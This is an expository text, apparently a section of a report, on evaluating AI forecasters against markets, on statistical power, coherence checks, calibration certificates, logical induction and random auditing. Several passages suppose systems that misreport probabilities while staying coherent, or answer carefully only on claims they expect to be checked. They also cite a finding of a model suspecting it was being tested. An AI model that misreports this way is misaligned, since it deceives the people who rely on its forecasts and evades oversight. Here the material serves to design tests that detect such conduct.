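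### Copying the market price

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus calculated what a forecaster who simply repeated this price would score on the benchmark's published scale, where always saying 50% scores about 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

| Forecaster on market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
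| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models did much better when they were given the price, but they would have done even better by repeating it. About three quarters of the leaderboard entries (204 of 273) scored no higher than they would have by copying the price.

Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. *The Copier Line* describes this as losing to the price in the prompt, but the scores behind the result use the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084 for the price in the prompt). Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Each would count as significantly better than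 the market if it were the only forecaster tested.

Scores on this scale can be compared only if they are from the same date, because the scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August even though their forecasts had not changed.

### AI forecasters against markets

The best models and the betting odds performed almost equally well at forecasting the World Cup. The Brier scores here add up the squared errors for all three possible results, and the calibration error covers only the result to which each model gave the highest probability.

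| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting odds | 0.4688 | 0.807 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.806 | 0.116 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | 0.803 | 0.097 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.4729 | 0.814 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.820 | 0.068 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that no model beat the market, which is true of the Brier score over the whole tournament. However, Grok and Claude did slightly better than the market on the logarithmic score, and three models had better Brier scores than the odds in the knockout stage. These differences are too small to mean much over 104 matches, and the study reports no significance tests. The knockout odds were also opening prices, so the models may have had newer information than the odds reflected.

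Gemini had the lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score. The other three models considerably underestimated how often their favorites would win, but their better Brier scores suggest that they were better at separating likely results from unlikely ones. All four models favored the same result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities for a win by the first-named team closely followed the odds.

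In *ForecastGym*, the last market price before each event forecast better than the four main models, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with their 0.217 to 0.244. On standard sports questions, the models came within 0.004 of the market, which fits the World Cup result. Almost all of the gap came from other subjects, such as album sales and awards.

Tao and colleagues also separated calibration from refinement, which is how well a forecaster gives different probabilities to questions with different outcomes. The average forecast of the four models was about as well calibrated as the market but only about half as good on refinement. One reason was missing information. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000.

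Models also misread evidence they had. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All the models had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, but three of them gave probabilities of 43% to 60%, while the market probability was 6%. An AI judge given the outcomes attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missed public information as to misreading, though missing facts are easier to spot in hindsight.

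The choice of search service changed Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst models. A benchmark score therefore measures a model together with its search tools.

Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap. On 54 questions with a matching Polymarket contract, three of their eight agents scored slightly better than the market. These agents could choose their own searches and make up to 100 tool calls per question, whereas the models in *ForecastGym* had to use evidence that other software had collected. Better research may explain part of the difference. Chance may also explain part of it, because 54 questions are too few to detect a modest advantage.

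### Forecasts from the question alone

Tests without search measure how well a model can forecast using only what it learned in training. On the questions that Li and colleagues treated as new, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. A constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of yes answers, which is known only in hindsight, scored 0.216. The smaller model Qwen2.5-7B did worse than this constant, at 0.234.

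Leaked answers may have helped three of the Claude models. But Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score, and it was the only Claude model whose listed cutoff came before the boundary. Leaks are therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage, although that cutoff is an estimate.

In *ForecastGym*, by contrast, no model without search beat a constant forecast of 50%. Tao and colleagues had left out questions with market prices below 10% or above 90%, which removed many of the events that can be predicted from general knowledge alone.

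### When a weaker model improves a stronger forecast

A model that scores worse than the market can still contain information that would improve the market's forecasts. Suppose a market gives every event a 60% chance, but half of the events really have a 70% chance and half have a 50% chance. A model distinguishes the two kinds, but its forecasts are too extreme, at 90% for the first kind and 30% for the second. The market's expected Brier score is 0.24 and the model's is 0.27, where lower is better. Moving the market's forecasts one third of the way towards the model's gives the correct chances, 70% and 50%, and lowers the expected score to 0.23.

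In general, let g be the market's forecast, f the model's and y the outcome. The combined forecast is g + λ(f − g), and its expected Brier score is lowest when

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²],

where E means the average over questions. The model is useful if it tends to be above the market when the market is too low, and below it when the market is too high. If its disagreements are unrelated to the market's errors, λ is zero and the model adds nothing.

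Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 settled questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. They first recalibrated these forecasts using earlier outcomes, so that the language models would get no credit for fixing simple miscalibration. They used four open models from the gpt-oss and Llama families, none with search tools.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
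| Best single language model | 0.0946 |
| Recalibrated external forecast | 0.0757 |
| Combination of all sources | 0.0732 |

The combination reduced the score by 3.35%, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 4.9%. A different method of recalibrating the external forecast improved its score only to 0.0756, so most of the gain seems to come from information in the models' forecasts. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was similar (0.0023), but its interval (−0.0004 to 0.0049) included zero.

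The models helped least where many people had already contributed. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket the gain was 0.0004, too small to distinguish from zero. Showing the models the external forecast first cut their contribution roughly in half. A benchmark that puts the market price in the prompt may therefore raise a model's score while making its forecast less useful to someone who already knows the price.

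### How many questions a test needs

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how much luck affects a comparison with the market. If the market says b, the agent says p and the event's probability is q, the difference between their squared errors on that question has a variance of

4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

An agent's measured advantage over the market is noisier when the agent disagrees more with the market, and has zero variance when the agent copies it. Suppose the two typically differ by 15 percentage points on events with a 50% chance. A test then needs about 350 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 0.02 at the 5% level. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about 1,400 questions, while 54 questions are enough only to detect an advantage of about 0.05.

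An advantage of 0.02 is close to the most an agent could have here. If it gave the correct probability every time and the market was always off by 15 points, its expected advantage would be 0.15², or 0.0225. If the market was always off by only five points, the advantage would be 0.0025, and a perfect agent would need about 2,500 questions to demonstrate it.

### Many questions, one event

These figures rest on the assumption that every question is an independent test. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. They had been more confident than the market in the Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and all three won. They may have judged each state better, but a single nationwide shift towards the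 Democrats would also have made them look better in all three states.

Suppose that forecaster A gives the Democrat a 60% chance in each of 16 races, forecaster B says 40%, and the correct figure is 50%, so neither forecaster is better. If the races are independent, the Democrats will win at least 12 of them only 3.8% of the time, so such a result would be fairly strong evidence for A. If one national swing decides all 16 races, then half the time the Democrats will win every race and A will look far better than B by luck alone.

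Real cases lie in between. By the variance formula for correlated state elections, N questions whose score differences have correlation ρ are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Foresight Arena, for example, plans 50 rounds of seven questions. If the questions within a round have a correlation of 0.2, each round is worth about 3.2 independent questions instead of seven. The 350 questions are then worth 159, and the test would need 770 to reach its intended power.

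Tiwari and colleagues allow for correlation between questions by sorting their 4,974 questions into 4,119 groups that share an event or series, and calculating intervals from the groups. Tao and colleagues accept at most one question per event and treat repeated forecasts on the same question as a single unit. In the July test, Wang and colleagues calculated intervals as if the questions were independent, although many of the answers were probably correlated. Dominus did the same for ForecastBench. Both sets of intervals are probably too narrow.

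Adding more AI models does not solve the problem. The World Cup study has 416 forecasts, but they cover only 104 matches, and the models' forecasts mostly agreed.

### Checking the results repeatedly

ForecastBench updates its leaderboard every night, so readers can check repeatedly for a winner. The Forecasting Research Institute, Dominus, Tao, Wang, Tiwari and Li and their colleagues report p-values and intervals from conventional methods, which assume a single analysis of a fixed sample and are not valid under repeated checking. This matters more for a leaderboard that never closes than for a study with a fixed set of questions.

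E-processes, such as the capital of a Skeptic who bets against the forecasts, would solve this problem. The organizers would have to record when each forecast was made and when its question was settled, and choose the betting rule before seeing any outcomes. They would also have to treat questions that share an event as one bet, and wait for each bet to settle before staking its winnings.

The World Cup figures allow a rough version of this test if the matches are treated as independent. A Skeptic who bet against the odds using Grok's probabilities would have finished with about 1.5 times the starting capital, because Grok's logarithmic score was better by 0.004 over 104 matches and e^(0.004 × 104) is about 1.5. The multiple would have been 1.1 with Claude's probabilities, 0.5 with ChatGPT's and 0.3 with Gemini's. None of these is close to the threshold of 20, so the tournament gives no real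 evidence that any of the models can beat the market. The evidence against the models is also weak, since a Skeptic who used the odds to bet against Gemini, the model with the worst score, would have finished with only about 3.9 times the starting capital.

A leaderboard also has to account for the number of entrants. If Skeptic divides one unit of capital equally among bets on 527 AI systems, the stake on any one system must grow by a factor of 10,540 to bring the total to 20 by itself. Because capital grows exponentially when a system has a steady advantage, this takes only about three times as many questions as reaching 20 by testing that system alone.

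## Claims whose answers come late or never

People may want an AI system's opinion on claims that nobody can score soon, such as whether a new drug will prove safe over thirty years. If the answer will come eventually, a tester can wait for it, provided Skeptic doesn't stake winnings from bets that are still open. Other claims never get an answer, such as whether a war would have begun if a different candidate had won an election. Even without an answer, a tester can check whether the system's probabilities are consistent with one another.

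### A bet that cannot lose

Suppose events A and B can't both happen, like wins by the two teams in a football match. An AI system gives A a 60% chance, B a 50% chance, and "A or B" a 90% chance. The probability of "A or B" should equal the sum of the other two, but that sum is 110%.

Skeptic sells a ticket on A for 0.60 and a ticket on B for 0.50, and buys a ticket on "A or B" for 0.90. Skeptic then has 0.20 before the match begins and keeps it whatever happens.

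| Outcome | Ticket on A | Ticket on B | Ticket on "A or B" | Skeptic's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | pays out 1 | 0 | receives 1 | 0.20 |
| B happens | 0 | pays out 1 | receives 1 | 0.20 |
| Neither happens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of probabilities is open to a Dutch book exactly when it is incoherent, meaning that no probability distribution agrees with all of them.

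Incoherence also makes forecasts less accurate. If the system lowered A and B by 6.7 percentage points each and raised "A or B" by the same amount, its probabilities would be coherent, and its total squared error on the three questions would fall by 0.013 whether A, B or neither happened. But we can't tell from the Dutch book which number was wrong. Lowering only A, to 40%, would also make the probabilities coherent, but it would make the forecasts worse if A happened.

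### How coherent language models are

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for such bets against 15 models. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and divided the possible returns for the next trading day into four ranges. Four ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, and they asked about each event in a separate session. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date. For each set of answers, they calculated the largest profit that Skeptic could guarantee per ticket traded. In the example of A and B, Skeptic makes 0.20 on three tickets, or 0.067 per ticket. A set of answers can be made coherent by changing each answer by at most this profit per ticket, and no smaller limit would be enough.

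In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to the two combined. The parts add up to only 78.33%, so Skeptic could buy both parts, sell the combination, and make 0.011 per ticket.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although some models may have seen the outcomes in training.

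Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions they gave GPT-OSS-120B. Adding a news headline about the company made its answers less coherent. So did most irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Random variation explains little of this model's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. When the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. A tester who wants to know how a system answers separate users should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions.

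### Consistency as a guide to accuracy

If coherent models are usually more accurate, coherence might substitute for a score before the answers are known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this idea with ten logical rules. One rule requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to 100%. Another requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of "A and B".

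Violations were common. OpenAI's o1-mini broke the negation rule on more than half of the pairs, counting only violations at least as serious as giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation. Some rules predicted accuracy much better than others.

| Rule | Correlation with Brier score, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| A, B given A, and "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
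| A claim and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations also tended to have worse Brier scores. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models do better at both tasks.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that queries a model with several related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree. It followed the consistency rules it was built to satisfy more closely, but it did not reliably improve on other consistency rules or on accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. A forecaster who always says 50% perfectly satisfies the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Consistency is a poor training target on its own, and it becomes weaker evidence of accuracy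 once developers train for it.

Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 consistency checks based on 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Once the questions resolve, researchers can test whether early consistency predicted accuracy over several years.

### Bounding calibration error without answers

Logical relations can sometimes prove that a system is miscalibrated before anyone knows a single outcome. Suppose a system answers "Will it happen?" and "Will it not happen?" about many events, and its average answers are 80% and 40%. If a share f of the events happen, the gaps between average answer and frequency are

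|0.8 − f| and |0.4 − (1 − f)|.

The average answers add up to 1.2 and the frequencies to 1, so the two gaps add up to at least 0.2 whatever f is. A question's expected calibration error (ECE) is never smaller than its gap, so the average ECE of the two questions is at least 0.1.

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, develops this into a general method. Skeptic bets against each set of related answers. It can't see the outcome, so it records the profit it would make in the worst case. Suppose its stake on each question depends only on the answer to that question, and it trades at most one ticket on each. Then its expected profit, averaged over the questions, is a lower bound on their average ECE. Kato calls this bound a certificate.

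The restriction on stakes is necessary because incoherent answers can be calibrated. Suppose half of the events happen, and the system always answers "Will it happen?" correctly with 100% or 0%, but always answers "Will it not happen?" with 50%. Both series of answers are perfectly calibrated, yet every pair adds up to 150% or 50%. A Skeptic who could see both answers before betting would profit every time. A count of incoherent pairs can therefore overstate how miscalibrated a system is.

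Tiny changes in the answers can also make the bound jump. If the 50% answers become 50.1% when the event will happen and 49.9% when it won't, the highest provable bound rises from zero to just over 0.25. Kato avoids such jumps by letting Skeptic's stakes change only gradually with the answers, as in the smooth calibration error. The resulting bound is positive in exactly the same cases but may be much smaller.

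Kato tested four systems that sort texts by topic, using news articles and encyclopedia entries. Seven of the eight combinations of system and collection passed a pilot stage, and all seven then produced positive certificates, from 0.029 to 0.194. The first positive results came after 170 to 1,580 texts. Comparison with the correct labels suggested that the certificates accounted for between half and nine tenths of the actual error. The tests assume that the texts are independent draws from one source, which is harder to defend for a mixed list of forecasts about wars and elections.

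If the tester has stated the logical relations correctly, a positive certificate gives a lower bound on the average calibration error over a set of related questions. At least one question must have an error that large, but the certificate doesn't show which one. In the example, the 80% answers may be exactly right and the 40% answers 20 points too high. The certificate also gives no upper bound on the error. A certificate of zero means only that the answers do not contradict calibration.

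A coherent forecaster can be wrong about everything, as in Andrews and Sarkar's example of one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. It can also be dishonest throughout. A system that believes a product launch has a 20% chance of being on time can say 80%, put the chance of a delay at 20%, and make all its related answers fit the false figure. It will then pass every consistency check, and every certificate will be zero.

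### Probabilities for mathematical claims

Coherence is too strict a standard for mathematical claims. A coherent forecaster must give 100% to any claim that follows from the rules of arithmetic and 0% to any claim they rule out. Those rules determine the 87,653rd digit of π, so someone who hasn't calculated it and gives a 10% chance that it is a 7 is incoherent, even though 10% is a sensible forecast.

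*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard that a reasoner with limited computing power can meet. Each day, the reasoner states prices for mathematical claims, and traders buy and sell tickets that pay 1 if the claim is true. A separate process publishes proofs over time. On any day, a trader's holdings have a set of possible values consistent with the proofs so far. A trader exploits the reasoner if these values never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit.

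A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if a computer can work out its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The trades must also change continuously with the prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard. Their program works in three steps:

1. It lists all efficient traders one after another and adds one more to its calculations each day. Each trader gets a limited budget.
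2. It combines them into a single trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, so could the combined one.
3. On day n, it searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ, whichever claims turn out to be true. These gains can never add up to more than 1.

Suitable prices exist for much the same reason as in defensive forecasting, where a continuous stake must be zero at some price.

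If a reasoner meets this standard, the probability it gives each claim approaches a limit, and together the limits obey the laws of probability. If a simple program can generate a series of true claims, the reasoner eventually gives each new one a probability close to 1, even if its proof won't appear for years. If no efficient method predicts the later digits of π, the reasoner's probability that a given digit is a 7 approaches 10% for digits further along.

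The standard also restricts the prices of claims that never get an answer. Suppose mathematicians can prove "A or B" but can never prove A or B separately. A trader buys ten tickets on A at 0.20 and ten on B at 0.30, for a total of 5. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the holdings are worth at least 10, although nobody will ever learn which claim is true. If the reasoner kept offering those prices, the trader could gain without limit. But this only constrains how the two prices relate. Calibration still depends on feedback. Garrabrant and colleagues can guarantee that average prices match the frequency of true claims in a series if the reasoner can learn each answer before pricing the next claim. Without such feedback, their guarantee requires that frequency to converge.

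None of these results gives a useful limit on how long the wait will be. Suppose a program could calculate, for any provable claim and any level below 1, a deadline after which the claim's price stays above that level. One could then test whether a claim is provable by searching for a proof while also checking whether the price is at or below any level after that level's deadline. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable claim settles below 1. The program could therefore be used to decide which claims are provable, which no program can do.

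In the online discussion *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a critic argues that the logical induction standard ignores how quickly a reasoner corrects its errors. The critic compares it to solving an equation by trying every fraction in an arbitrary order, which also eventually gets arbitrarily close to the solution. A defender replies that much of theoretical computer science consists of long-run results, and that this one proves a solution exists without claiming to be practical. The reply is a fair defense of the theorem, but the critic's point is decisive for testing AI systems, because a reasoner could state absurd prices for a million days and still be a logical inductor. No finite record can therefore show that a system falls short of the standard.

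### From scored claims to unscored ones

Since coherence can't show that a system is right, people usually rely on its record elsewhere. The argument runs as follows:

1. The system is calibrated on the questions that have answers.
2. The questions without answers are similar in every way that matters.
3. The system treats both kinds alike.
4. Its probabilities are therefore about as reliable on the questions without answers.

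A system may be well calibrated on answered questions because it, or a layer added to it, uses the answers to correct for past errors. Neither can do this for claims that are never answered, so a tester should prefer a record of forecasts made without feedback.

The questions that get answers are rarely a fair sample of all questions. They tend to have short deadlines, clear wording and public data. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 80% to each of 1,000 claims, only 400 of them can be checked, and 320 of those are true. The system looks perfectly calibrated, but if the other 600 are unknown, the share of true claims among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 32% to 92%. We can only narrow this range by assuming something about how similar the unchecked claims are to the checked ones.

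A tester can sometimes connect an unanswered claim to one that will get an answer. Suppose a system gives a drug a 30% chance of approval by 2040. It also gives next year's trial a 50% chance of success. If the trial succeeds, it gives approval a 60% chance, and if the trial fails, no chance. These numbers are coherent, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The trial's result will provide some evidence about the 50% chance of success, but none about the 60% chance of approval after a success.

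Some evidence suggests that models treat near and distant questions differently. Andrews and Sarkar also asked models about a single day's stock return two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.007 to 0.008 per ticket, compared with 0.002 for the next trading day. The distant questions had longer and more complicated wording, which may explain part of the difference. Even if the answers had been equally coherent, they might not have been equally accurate.

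A system that can tell which claims will be checked, from obvious clues such as a deadline next month or a named data source, may deliberately answer them differently. Training may have the same effect without any intent to deceive, because only claims with answers can earn a reward for accuracy. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that, compared with other recent Claude models, this one more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Such suspicion makes a model's behavior outside tests harder to predict. The finding concerns tests of behavior in general and does not show that the model states different probabilities when it expects a check.

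### Checking claims at random

A tester can weaken the link between expecting a check and answering carefully by choosing at random which claims to check, after the system has answered all of them. This suits claims that the tester could settle with some effort or expense, for example by repeating an experiment or paying a specialist to investigate. If the system can't predict the choice, it can't answer carefully only on the claims that will be checked. Under a proper scoring rule, honesty remains optimal at any nonzero chance of a check, provided that chance doesn't depend on the answer, but when the chance is small, lying lowers the expected score only slightly.

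Random choice also makes the checked claims a fair sample of all the claims the tester could have checked. The probabilities come from the tester's own random draw, so the tester can estimate the share of true claims in the full set without a model of how the outcomes arise.

Suppose the system makes N claims, k of them are false statements of fact, and the tester checks n. The chance of finding at least one false claim is

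1 − C(N − k, n)/C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n claims from N. With 20 false claims among 1,000, checking 100 gives an 88% chance of finding at least one, and checking 138 raises it to 95%. If only one claim is false, checking 100 finds it just 10% of the time.

These figures assume that a check always reveals a false claim. A misstated probability is much harder to detect, because one outcome rarely shows that a forecast was wrong. Suppose a system gives every claim a 90% chance of being true. This is correct for nine tenths of the claims, but only 80% of the remaining tenth are true, and the system expects nobody to check those. About 89% of the claims in a random sample from the whole set will be true. Even a Skeptic who bets using the correct figure of 89% would typically need about 5,500 checks to multiply its capital by 20. If the tester can guess which claims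 the system expects to go unchecked, and samples only from those, about 68 checks are enough.

Random checking cannot catch misreports on claims that nobody can settle. If 600 of 1,000 claims have no obtainable answer and a system misreports only on those, checking all of the other 400 will not catch it.
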